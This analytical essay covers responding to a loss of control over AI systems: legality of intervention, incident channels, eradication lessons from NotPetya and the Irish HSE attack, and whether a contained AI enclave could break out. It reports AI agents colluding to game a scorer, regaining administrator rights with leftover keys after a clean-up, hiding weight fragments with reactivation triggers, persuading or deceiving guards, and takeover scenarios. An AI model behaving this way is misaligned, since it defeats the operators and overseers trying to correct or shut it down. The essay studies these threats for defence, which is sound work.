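Sabotage could also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. He adds that victims may be unable to trace a covert attack, which weakens any threat of punishment. A state whose training run failed by accident might also blame a rival.

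Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into lasting dominance. They think the impulse to sabotage exists with or without rules, and that rules can make it less dangerous. They may be right about the impulse, which would be a reason to hold talks about red lines and inspections, but it does not show that states could agree on either.

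Whether an intervention is lawful depends on how far it escalates. *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that carefully designed cyber sabotage of China's AI development could stay below the thresholds of force and prohibited intervention. States that regard any harmful intrusion into their networks as a breach of sovereignty would disagree. Physical attacks are much harder to justify. When Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned it. Threatening an attack can also be unlawful, since the International Court of Justice regards a threat of force as unlawful if carrying it out would be. This is a problem for deterrence, which relies on stating the threat openly.

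On 28 February 2026, after American and Israeli air strikes, Iran attacked data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A legal analysis on Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment of the two countries started an international armed conflict with them. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) argues that the data centre attacks were likely war crimes and stresses that many civilian services share such buildings. A state that bombed a data centre to contain an AI system would face the same questions about civilians, although Iran was fighting a war and had no such system to contain.

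*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose Article XII provides for "Protective Actions" against states that develop superintelligence. These could include limited military force as a last resort, which would have to stop once the threat had gone. Members could consent to this among themselves, within the limits on advance consent. The treaty could not authorise force against a country that had not joined, because the UN Charter prevails over other agreements.

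### Legal and legitimate intervention

Whether an intervention is lawful does not determine whether it is wise or widely accepted. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's authority, and an independent commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. Outsiders could be in a similar position if an AI system were plainly killing people from inside a state that a permanent member of the Council protected with its veto.

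Relying on legitimacy alone is dangerous because the intervening state usually assesses its own evidence. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the UN Security Council with intelligence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. UN inspectors in Iraq had found no stockpiles and wanted more time. The United States and its allies invaded in March, and the American-led survey team that searched afterwards found no stockpiles either.

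A claim that another government has lost control of its AI could be even easier to abuse. A government would deny it whether or not it was true, so outsiders could learn nothing from a denial. The AI system or the accuser could have faked any logs and recordings. Outsiders should therefore ask for something that only a government in control is likely to manage, such as switching the platform off for an hour while neutral inspectors watch. A refusal would still not prove the claim, since governments have other reasons to keep foreigners out of their data centres. The accuser should also publish what evidence it can and let a state with nothing to gain examine the rest.

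Proportionality covers harm to people inside the country as well as damage outside it. Suppose a neighbour estimates a 20% chance that the island's platform will cause it $10 billion of damage, and could prevent this with a strike that costs the neighbour $0.5 billion. Counting only its own losses, it gains $1.5 billion on average by striking. But if the strike would also cost the islanders $5 billion in lost services and lives, the total cost is $5.5 billion, far more than the $2 billion of damage the strike prevents on average. The neighbour should then look for a less harmful measure, even if a lawyer could defend the strike.

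The islanders can rarely vote on an intervention, but outsiders can consult their parliament, doctors and community leaders in person. In 2005 governments accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and agreed that any use of force for this purpose would go through the Security Council. These grounds do not include losing control of an AI system. If foreign forces took over the island, the law of occupation would require them to supply food and medicine as far as they could.

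Interveners can also lose support by doing more than they announced. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's campaign ended with the fall of Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China complained that NATO had exceeded the mandate, and they cited Libya when they blocked resolutions on Syria. A mandate to stop an AI system should therefore specify which machines it covers, set an end date and rule out changing the government.

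### Channels and panels in late 2026

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a US–China "communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the announcement included no start date, no list of incidents that would justify using the channel and no description of what each side would share. Those are the points that the nuclear convention settled:

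| | Nuclear notification convention | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radioactivity that may cross a border and matter for safety abroad | Not announced |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | Not announced |
| Content | Time, place, nature of the accident, expected spread | Not announced |
| Countries that receive a warning | All that may be affected | The United States and China |

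In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggested that one trigger for using the channel could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He added that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, then a common threshold and technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to be used only for more serious incidents, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, the July break-in at Hugging Face would probably not qualify. The channel would also not cover a case like the OpenAI agent in the Australian health portal, because Australia is not a party.

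On 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would use their next talks, in Shenzhen, to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

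VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese state news agency's account is more general, with Xi calling on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

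Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi on 20 November, but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither KJZZ nor VOA reported that the incident channel had opened. Bessent's promise of 11 November is therefore the latest definite statement about it, and a government that lost control of an AI system today would have to rely on ordinary diplomatic contacts.

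The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could one day help to judge evidence. Its 40 members, from 37 countries, serve three-year terms independently of any government or company. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, it found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions and no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Maria Ressa, a co-chair, said the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, so these warnings are probably cautious.

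Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, and a fuller one is due in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Many of the governments that would vote on an intervention could therefore not check the evidence themselves. The panel could not currently do this for them, because its role is scientific and it has no mandate to inspect a country's systems during an emergency.

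## Retaking the affected systems and checking that they are clean

Once the boundary holds, people still have to retake the systems inside it. This requires eradication, which means removing every working copy, account and foothold of the uncontrolled system. A foothold is anything that would let it return, such as a hidden program, a stolen key or an extra administrator account. Eradication must be finished before the restrictions end. At OpenAI in July 2026, agents reached the internet again two days after the first clean-up.

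### Dormant copies and restrictions that never end

Gruetzemacher calls this stage threat neutralisation and places it between containment and recovery. After an accidental loss of control, it may only mean switching off the mechanism through which the systems drove one another. An adversarial system can prepare for it. In his example, an AI system hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When reports show that restrictions are ending, the program reassembles the system and starts it with instructions written before containment. The new copy would also have information about how the previous attempt failed.

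This is a thought experiment, and Gruetzemacher concedes that running a model this way might be very slow and take too much computing. But the pieces could lie outside the boundary, where no search of the affected area would find them. Responders could instead look for the trigger by feeding the area's machines invented news of a reopening while the area is still isolated, and watching which ones react. A capable system might recognise that the news is fake, just as some Gemini agents recognised a copied website in October.

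Authorities can avoid searching the affected systems by leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but not the network. Gruetzemacher considers this certain to work but very costly. He also expects the AI system to show no activity, which would tempt people to reconnect. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence that the systems are clean, but he thinks authorities would do it only after nearly existential damage.

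That pessimism is more justified for society-wide infrastructure than for a bounded area. One company can replace or rebuild all its computers, and a region can keep a few systems off the network permanently.

Gruetzemacher wants systems to restart in a safe mode, and he suggests giving AI data centres their own version of it. That version might load minimal software from a copy that cannot be altered, with no AI model running and no outside connection.

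### The order of work

The same five steps apply to a firm, a sector and a country, here the three invented cases:

| Step | Software firm | Regional grid | Island state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the sites and their power | Guard the server room and have the cloud provider freeze the rented machines | Send crews to substations and batteries, and disconnect the agents' remote controls | Police with paper orders take over the data centre, its generators and the cable station |
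| Run essential services by hand | Pay staff through a bank branch | Give orders by telephone while batteries follow fixed local rules | Pay welfare in cash from printed lists and dispatch police by radio |
| Rebuild from trusted copies | Restore code and accounts from before the agents copied the keys | Reload controllers from offline copies | Restore tax and welfare records from archives |
| Reconnect in stages, with a test at each | Internal network, then a few customers, then the internet | One supplier at a time, with a small share of supply | One ministry at a time, with foreign links last |
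| Keep a way back | Be able to cut each connection again within minutes | Keep crews on site through the first cold evenings | Keep the paper procedures and the staff who know them |

Responders should regain physical control first, because a system that controls the power supply or the door locks can interrupt everything else they do. If they contained the system by cutting the power, they should disconnect the network before turning the power back on, as Gruetzemacher notes, because machines that restart may start the system again. If a whole region has lost power, the crews doing the black start need equipment that the agents cannot control.

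Manual operation comes before rebuilding because it reduces the pressure to hurry, and it needs its own plan. Before NotPetya, Maersk had a single plan for keeping its business running and restoring its computers, and that plan did not cover losing all of them. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, has since advised firms to keep the two plans separate, according to Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019).

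As with training data, a copy is trustworthy only if it predates the first unauthorised action and the uncontrolled system has been unable to alter it since then. Staff also have to check or re-enter all later work.

### Maersk's rebuild after NotPetya

When NotPetya reached Maersk in June 2017, Banks had the whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours. The malware destroyed 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of 1,200 applications, according to Computer Weekly. Banks decided to rebuild the machines instead of cleaning them, which he thinks saved eight to ten days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). He recalls that Microsoft could unlock the machines, but only one at a time. This seems to conflict with the usual finding that NotPetya scrambled data beyond repair.

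Maersk needed its directory, the database of users, computers and permissions in a Windows network, before anyone could log in to a rebuilt machine. One copy survived because a power cut had taken a server in West Africa offline. Banks places the server in Lagos, while Andy Greenberg, writing in *Wired*, places it in Ghana. An administrator removed the disk and Maersk had it flown to the recovery team. Banks says this saved up to four weeks.

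The rest of the work followed in order, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* (2019):

- In the first three days, Maersk designed a new, stronger Windows installation and retrieved the directory.
- From day four to day nine, it rebuilt the directory and set up the first 2,000 laptops.
- Within two weeks, it had restored every application that the company used worldwide.
- Within four weeks, it had rebuilt every laptop.

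Some obstacles were mundane. Maersk wanted to send the new installation to its offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough. So it used the networks of Microsoft, IBM and the consultancy Deloitte to send the files to their local offices, where staff copied them onto sticks. Maersk also trained sales staff to set up computers.

Deloitte says it checked the security of more than 1,200 new servers in ten days and worked out how to stop the program from infecting them again. The account is promotional, but it shows that Maersk also had the rebuilt servers checked. Banks recalls 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM, whereas Deloitte puts its own team at just over 130 professionals.

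Accounts of how long the recovery took also differ, partly because they measure different things. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, work that would normally take at least six months, according to Supply Chain Dive. Deloitte says restoring the core systems took five weeks, and Banks says the business took three months to recover fully.

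Maersk first announced a loss of up to $300 million, which was probably too low. Later, Banks put lost revenue at $350 million and, in 2025, put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. If both figures are right, the total was more than $1 billion.

Maersk kept most of its cargo moving while it worked almost without computers. Volume fell by 20%, according to Snabe. Port authorities knew what had happened and let Maersk file four weeks of customs papers afterwards, so 95% of containers still arrived on time, according to Banks.

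NotPetya was easier to remove than an adversarial AI system might be. By Banks's account it ran out of machines to infect after seven minutes, and nobody was inside the network choosing what to hide. The surviving copy of the directory was safe because its server had been switched off. An AI system that had been in the network for weeks could have added its own accounts to that copy before the server was switched off.

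### Ireland's health service in 2021

Early on 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted computers at the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. That morning the HSE switched off all its systems, which included more than 70,000 devices at about 4,000 locations. Staff lost email and networked telephones and went back to paper. Radiation treatment stopped at five centres, and the HSE arranged for urgent patients to go to private hospitals, according to the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022).

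PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, describes the recovery. Like Maersk, the HSE restored its main directory first, within days. It had no list of its most important clinical systems, so teams could not start with the most urgent work until clinicians had helped set priorities. On 24 May the HSE and its security contractor released a "go-to-green" process, a set of requirements every system had to meet before rejoining the network.

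Hospitals where the attackers had been active then passed through three gateways. At the first, they got their internal systems back without internet access. At the second, they could use the internet for some specific activities, and at the third they returned to normal use. Mandiant, the security contractor, had to look for traces of the attackers before a hospital could reconnect.

| Time after the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications restored | Community care applications restored |
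|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 48% | 40% |
| Two months | 94% | 85% | 94% |
| Three months | 100% | 95% | 98% |

By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, 1,075 of 1,087 applications were working. Staff then had to enter months of paper notes, and the HSE reported that it could not retrieve some data.

Even this pace depended on luck. About a week after the attack, the criminals published a tool for decrypting the files. Mandiant tested it, reverse-engineered it and wrote a more stable version before the HSE used it. PwC thinks that without the tool, the HSE would very probably have taken considerably longer to recover and lost data, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. Responders facing an uncontrolled AI system cannot count on such help.

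The HSE spent €51 million dealing with the attack in 2021. That figure leaves out the costs of hospitals run by independent bodies, and the staff time spent on the clean-up and on paper records. The HSE first estimated that the security improvements PwC recommended would cost €657 million over seven years.

Ireland's recovery took longer than Maersk's partly because fewer people worked on it. The HSE had about 350 IT staff for 70,000 devices, while Banks had about 2,000 for a similar number, plus the outside help. Many Irish hospitals also ran their own networks, so the HSE and Mandiant had to agree a separate plan with each hospital the attackers had entered.

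### How many footholds an inspection misses

Suppose a firm has 10,000 machines, 100 of them hold a foothold, and inspection finds each foothold with a probability of 99%. On average it misses one. The chance that at least one remains is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

The firm is therefore more likely than not to have a surviving foothold. If a second inspection also finds 99% of footholds, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the average number missed by both falls to 0.01 and the chance that any remain falls to about 1%.

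That gain depends on the scanners missing footholds independently of each other. Two scanners that both rely on a machine's own operating system may get the same false information from it. Suppose the second scanner cannot detect half of the footholds that the first one misses, because they sit in the chips that start the computer. The chance that at least one foothold remains then falls only to about 40%.

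Replacing every machine avoids the search. The table assumes that inspection costs $50 a machine, that a replacement costs $1,500, and that any surviving foothold leads to a second loss of control costing $200 million:

| Approach | Cost of the work | Chance that a foothold remains | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspection | $0.65 million | 63% | $127 million |
| Two inspections with a shared blind spot | $1.15 million | 40% | $81 million |
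| Two independent inspections | $1.15 million | 1% | $3 million |
| Replace every machine | $15 million | None, if the new machines and data are clean | $15 million |

Replacement is cheaper than one inspection if a second loss of control would cost more than about $23 million. It is cheaper than two inspections with a shared blind spot above about $35 million, but cheaper than two independent inspections only above about $1.4 billion. A firm that doubts its inspections are independent should therefore set a much lower threshold for replacing or rebuilding everything.

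The table makes replacing machines look better than it is, because staff have to load old data and access keys onto the new ones. At OpenAI, agents regained administrator rights using key material left in a shared store, and new hardware would not have prevented that.

In practice nobody knows how many footholds there are or how good the inspection is, but two independent inspections can provide an estimate. If one finds 90 footholds, the other finds 80, and 72 appear on both lists, the total is about 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100. Together they found 98, so about two remain undiscovered. This estimate leaves out footholds that neither method can detect. Responders can also plant harmless test footholds and count how many the inspectors find.

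A rate of 99% may be too high. Four days before the Irish ransomware ran, a hospital asked its security supplier about warnings from its antivirus software. The supplier replied that the software had dealt with the threat and the risk was low. PwC found that the software had failed to quarantine the malicious files, and the ransomware later ran at that hospital.

### Speed or certainty

Another day of checking is worthwhile if it lowers the expected cost of a second loss of control by more than the cost of a day's isolation. Suppose isolation costs the firm $2 million a day. An independent second inspection lowers the chance of a surviving foothold from 63% to 1%, which saves about $125 million on average and so justifies up to 62 more days of isolation. A third inspection of the same quality would save about $2 million, which justifies one more day.

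Waiting can harm a hospital's patients, and a formula in dollars hides that harm. The Irish gateways were better than a single date for everyone, because a hospital could use its own records and laboratory systems while the riskier internet connections stayed closed. An operator can also restore urgent services on a few new machines and leave the old ones for later.

Haste and exhaustion also weaken the checks. Banks said he did not go home for 70 days. The HSE's managers identified burnout as a risk within the first week and introduced rotas. Tired inspectors may pass a machine that is still compromised, so teams need relief staff from the start.

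Restarting early is safer if a firm can quickly disconnect machines again. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, Maersk began to disconnect any suspicious device automatically and question its owner afterwards. When a related program, Bad Rabbit, later infected an employee's computer in Russia, it reached no other device at the company. If checks miss a compromised machine, the firm may then lose only that machine instead of having to shut down again, which makes further checking before the restart less valuable.

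### Cleaning up with AI when AI is the suspect

Responders may have too many files and logs to read without AI, as the investigators at OpenAI found. Gruetzemacher suggests that Vermeer's "hunter/killer" AI and "digital vermin" would be better suited to clean-up than to containment, because they do not quickly cut off what an uncontrolled system needs to survive. Even if such tools were available, a firm that has just lost control of one AI system would have good reason not to release another.

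A more modest arrangement is to use an AI tool to flag suspicious machines but never to certify one as clean. A false alarm leads the firm to rebuild one computer needlessly, but a missed foothold may let the suspect system return. The tool should run on separate computers with read-only access, and its model should have a different origin from the suspect one.

The other inspection should not use AI. Staff can compare a digital fingerprint of each program with that of a trusted copy, reading the disk from another computer so that the suspect machine cannot falsify the result. This finds altered programs but not stolen passwords, so they also replace every password and key.

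If an AI tool does the second inspection, and there is a 10% chance that it has been compromised and passes every foothold as clean, the chance that at least one foothold remains rises from 1% to about 7%. In the earlier example, this adds $12 million to the average cost.

Contained systems that are still running may also try to influence the people removing them. Gruetzemacher expects them to use persuasion and deception at this stage. Clean-up staff should therefore not talk to the systems, and no one person should be able to halt the removal on a system's advice.

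### Who declares the area recovered

The people inside the boundary are hurt most by isolation and have reason to declare success early, while outsiders who would suffer from a second escape have reason to delay. One workable arrangement is for the operator to state that a system is ready, an independent checker to test it, and whoever imposed a restriction to lift it. In Ireland, Mandiant reviewed the hospitals before they could rejoin the network, but it was not fully independent because the HSE was paying it. The checker of an AI system should also have had no part in building or running that system.

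No one has to declare the whole software firm clean, because its cloud provider, bank and customers can each decide when to accept its keys again. In the regional grid, the grid operator or regulator can readmit one supplier's agents at a time. The island's ministers can declare their own platform clean, but neighbouring governments control the foreign ends of the cable and will want their own inspectors to see the evidence. The ministers should make the declaration in person, as they should when requesting foreign help.

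Whoever declares the systems clean should also say what the declaration covers. Three months after the attack, the HSE considered all its servers decrypted. Staff could read the files again, but this did not mean that the HSE had fixed the weaknesses the attackers had used. PwC warned that the improvements made during recovery would not reduce the risk of another attack enough, and by June 2022 the HSE had fully carried out three of PwC's 83 main recommendations.

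## Whether a contained loss of control stays contained

Responders may stop before they have eradicated every uncontrolled system because they are exhausted, short of money or locked out. The remaining systems then stay in an enclave, meaning the firm, sector or country inside the containment boundary. People may still retake these systems, the systems may keep running inside the boundary with nobody able to direct them, or the loss of control may grow until the boundary fails.

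Persistence is the hardest of these to sustain, because the boundary has to hold every year and eradication has to succeed only once. Let e be the yearly rate at which responders manage to retake the systems, and f the yearly rate at which the boundary fails. If both rates stay constant, the chance that people retake the systems before the boundary fails is

e ÷ (e + f).

Suppose that each year responders have a 20% chance of regaining control (e) and the boundary has a 5% chance of failing (f). The chance that they regain control before the boundary fails is then about 80%. If responders give up, e drops to zero. The boundary then has about a 40% chance of failing within ten years, and it will fail eventually unless f falls. People who disagree about containment mostly disagree about f, which falls if the enclave runs out of supplies and rises if its systems improve faster than the defences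 around them.

### The likeliest course at each scale

| Scale | Accidental loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Reversed within hours or days | Reversed within weeks, perhaps after a second escape |
| Sector | Reversed within days if staff can work by hand | Reversed more slowly if staff can work by hand, otherwise persists |
| Country | Persists for years | Persists, with the highest chance of growth |

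Only the top row rests on direct evidence. Knight Capital's runaway orders stopped after 45 minutes, and CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. The closest case to an adversarial loss of control happened at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls it the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs and they did things that would be a serious felony if a human did them. OpenAI regained control about a day after it moved to end the runs, but agents had already returned once after an earlier clean-up. This is a single case, and the models ran only on the company's own machines.

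A loss of control that starts in one firm can persist if copies reach computers that nobody maintains. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines, which checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions. Security companies and internet registries cut the worm off from its authors by working out the lists in advance and registering or blocking the addresses. Ten years later hundreds of thousands of machines still carried it, though it was doing little harm. Conficker could not change its methods without its authors, but OpenAI's agents soon found a new way to leave messages after the first clean-up.

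The entries for sectors rely on analogy. The blackouts in North America, Spain and Portugal, and Ukraine all ended within hours or days, and AI caused none of them. In each case staff still knew how to restart the grid without AI. An accidental loss of control could last much longer in a sector where staff had forgotten how to restart operations without AI, a condition Gruetzemacher calls slow capture.

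No country has lost control of its AI systems, so the bottom row is a judgement. Loss of control seems most likely to persist in a country because a state that has let its old staff go cannot quickly return to relying on them, and because outsiders have little legal power to regain control on its behalf. An adversarial system in charge of a country would also have electricity, buildings and people who obey official orders.

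Gruetzemacher sorts adversarial systems by their strategic capability and by how deeply they are embedded in infrastructure. A "nuisance rogue" resists its operators but has little capability and is barely embedded. A capable system that has just broken free is in what he calls the self-exfiltration window, when it still depends on computers that people can identify. A swarm of weaker copies scattered across cloud servers and household devices is harder to remove, and a system that is both capable and deeply embedded is the worst case. This framework suggests that responders have their best chance of reversing a loss of control early, and that a loss that has lasted a year has probably become harder to reverse.

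### The case that containment is temporary

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as one "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). In his takeover scenario, a system prepares in secret and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. If he is right, a system that seems contained within one firm, sector or country may still be preparing to take over.

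An enclave could grow stronger over time in several ways. A trained model is easy to copy, so each new chip becomes another worker within minutes, while a human state needs about twenty years to raise one. Agents can also improve the software they run on. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months.

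Outsiders may also gain by trading with the enclave. Suppose one country would earn $1 billion by buying its drug designs or cheap software, but the trade would add one percentage point to the chance of a worldwide disaster costing $500 billion. The expected cost to the world is $5 billion, but if the country would bear only 2% of the damage, its own expected cost is $0.1 billion. It will trade unless others stop it, and so will other countries in the same position.

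Every later system is another chance for an escape. If ten developers each release three models a year, and each model has a 1% chance of escaping across a boundary, the chance of at least one escape is 26% in a year and 78% in five. If developers halved the chance per model every year, the five-year figure would drop to 44%. New losses of control will therefore probably happen, but this is little evidence of whether an existing one will break out, unless the new system joins the old one.

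### Cotra's argument after July 2026

Ajeya Cotra thinks new AI systems may well join older ones in a loss of control. Her essay on the Hugging Face attack describes one that could grow for a long time inside the firm where it began. She compares the incident with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier, when single agents edited test cases or opened files of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents ran joint projects that outlasted any one agent. Some gave up their own chance of passing so the group could learn something, and many helped others even when it did nothing for their own task.

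On that comparison, she felt the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover that begins with the AI company. Another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside a company. She expected leading agents to be capable of this within about six months of her essay, by the end of February 2027.

The later steps are more speculative. The hidden agents would weaken the tools meant to find them and draw newer, more capable models into the group. The company's staff would keep supplying computers and handing over more of their work to the agents, including the development of the next models. By the time the group controlled the company in practice, governments and armies might depend on the company's products. Containment would fail because customers had brought the systems into their own organizations,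 so there would be no escape for an alarm to detect.

The weakest step in her argument is the recruitment of newer models. The July agents had a shared problem because they worked on the same tests and faced the same scorer. Nobody has shown that a group like theirs would keep a purpose of its own from one generation of models to the next. There is some evidence in her favour, since agents from a different research model later used key material left in OpenAI's store to regain administrator rights. But they used it within their own run, and OpenAI's staff found them.

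"More than halfway" is also a feeling about distance on an undefined scale. Cotra's point about evidence is stronger. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. A group that did hide from people might not leave such a clear warning, so a lack of incidents in 2027 would not refute her.

### The conquistadors as a precedent

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the forecaster and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a military takeover doesn't require more power than the rest of the world combined. If he is right, outsiders can't assume they are safe from an enclave because it is small. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. By 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about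 a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had taken Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, which gave Portugal control over much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

Kokotajlo attributes these conquests to a moderate lead in technology combined with experience and diplomatic skill. The Spanish recruited the Aztecs' local enemies, who made up almost all of Cortés's army by the end. An AI system might likewise win by advising one human faction against another, without needing miraculous weapons.

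The usual objection is that smallpox and other European diseases destroyed the American empires. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that an empire 10,000 times as strong as its invaders would still be 1,000 times as strong after losing 90% of its strength. That calculation is too favourable to his argument, because an empire that loses most of its commanders and farmers may lose nearly all its ability to organise. He has since read several histories of the conquests and has not changed his overall opinion.

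The cases are also a selected sample, because they leave out failed expeditions. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. The successful invaders were in a very different position from an AI system behind a boundary. They came by sea, could send for reinforcements, and in the Americas met rulers who knew little about them. Moctezuma received Cortés as a guest in his capital, and the Inca emperor agreed to meet Pizarro.

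People outside a localized loss of control already know that something has gone wrong and where. Japan in the 1850s is a closer parallel for them than the peoples the conquistadors defeated. Its leaders had seen what British warships did to China, and they rebuilt their army and industry and avoided foreign rule. The conquistadors therefore support a narrower conclusion than Kokotajlo's. A small force is most dangerous to people who let it in, and to people whose rivals would rather ally with it than with them.

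### The case that containment can last

The most concrete reason to expect containment to last is that AI systems need supplies that few organisations can make. A state under embargo can grow food with old tools but cannot make advanced chips with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print those chips. Gruetzemacher suggests strengthening this dependence by design. Robots, for example, could have a hardware check that stops them working unless a site under human control regularly renews their permission. An enclave would then lose its existing robots as well as the chance to import more.

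Outsiders can also make attacks less certain to succeed. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater start from limits that bind any system however intelligent, such as those of computation, information theory and physics. In their example, Alice sends Bob a secret message while an AI adversary tries to read it. As the assumed adversary becomes more capable, the defenders take the keys offline, shield the room against radio signals, adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, the encrypted text reveals nothing about the content, however much computing power the adversary has.

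The adversary would then need people's cooperation, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion may fail and may expose whoever tries it. Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of persuading any one guard, and three guards must all agree. If the guards judge independently, each attempt has a 0.8% chance of succeeding. If the system keeps trying, but half of its failed attempts reach a supervisor who cuts off contact, its overall chance of success is about 1.6%.

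If a single false emergency can persuade all three guards at once, each attempt succeeds 20% of the time and the chance of success before discovery rises to 33%. Guards therefore need separate information as well as separate keys. In informal games that began in 2002, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and tried to talk human gatekeepers into releasing him. He persuaded some but not others.

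Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer of defence to slow the attacker and raise the chance of discovery, though they do not claim that a perfect defence exists. This approach suits an enclave well, because its neighbours mainly need to notice an attempt early and close the route. The argument is of little use where ordinary operators have not installed the layers, and most water companies and hospitals are far below Alice and Bob's standard.

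Hardening may also deter takeover attempts. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI system considering a takeover would face more uncertainty if outsiders had reduced its options and could credibly threaten to cut its supplies. But he also notes that a system expecting people to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. A contained system is in that position if it knows that responders are working to remove it. So pressure on the enclave may lead to more attempts, even though hardening makes each one less likely to succeed.

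### Attack, defence and the size of the lead

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the broadest case that defenders can keep up. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, in which one misaligned AI system gains control and kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay about the same, and he asks what happens if both sides have advanced AI. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reprints his reply with Kokotajlo's comments.

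For disease, he estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and better immune protection by a factor of 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles, which spreads from one person to about 12 to 18 others in an unprotected population. A factor of 18 would be roughly enough, but with a factor of 10 each case would still infect more than one other person. An attacker could also design a pathogen that spreads more easily than measles.

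In computer security, Buterin expects attackers to gain at first and defenders to win in the long run. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder will find many flaws, but once such tools are widely available, developers can use them to fix flaws before releasing their code. He also wants people to have a local AI, loyal to them, that checks messages for manipulation. The defence requires local authorities that the hostile AI does not control, protections that it cannot disable everywhere at once, and a public that it has not persuaded not to defend itself.

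Kokotajlo replies that power will already be too concentrated for this. He thinks that a six-month lead during very rapid progress would probably be decisive, and that making their systems trustworthy would put companies more than three months behind. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, answers that a six-month lag seems tolerable because physical infrastructure takes years to build. Lukas Finnveden argues that if several AI systems are misaligned and none is trustworthy, they may cooperate against people and divide the gains.

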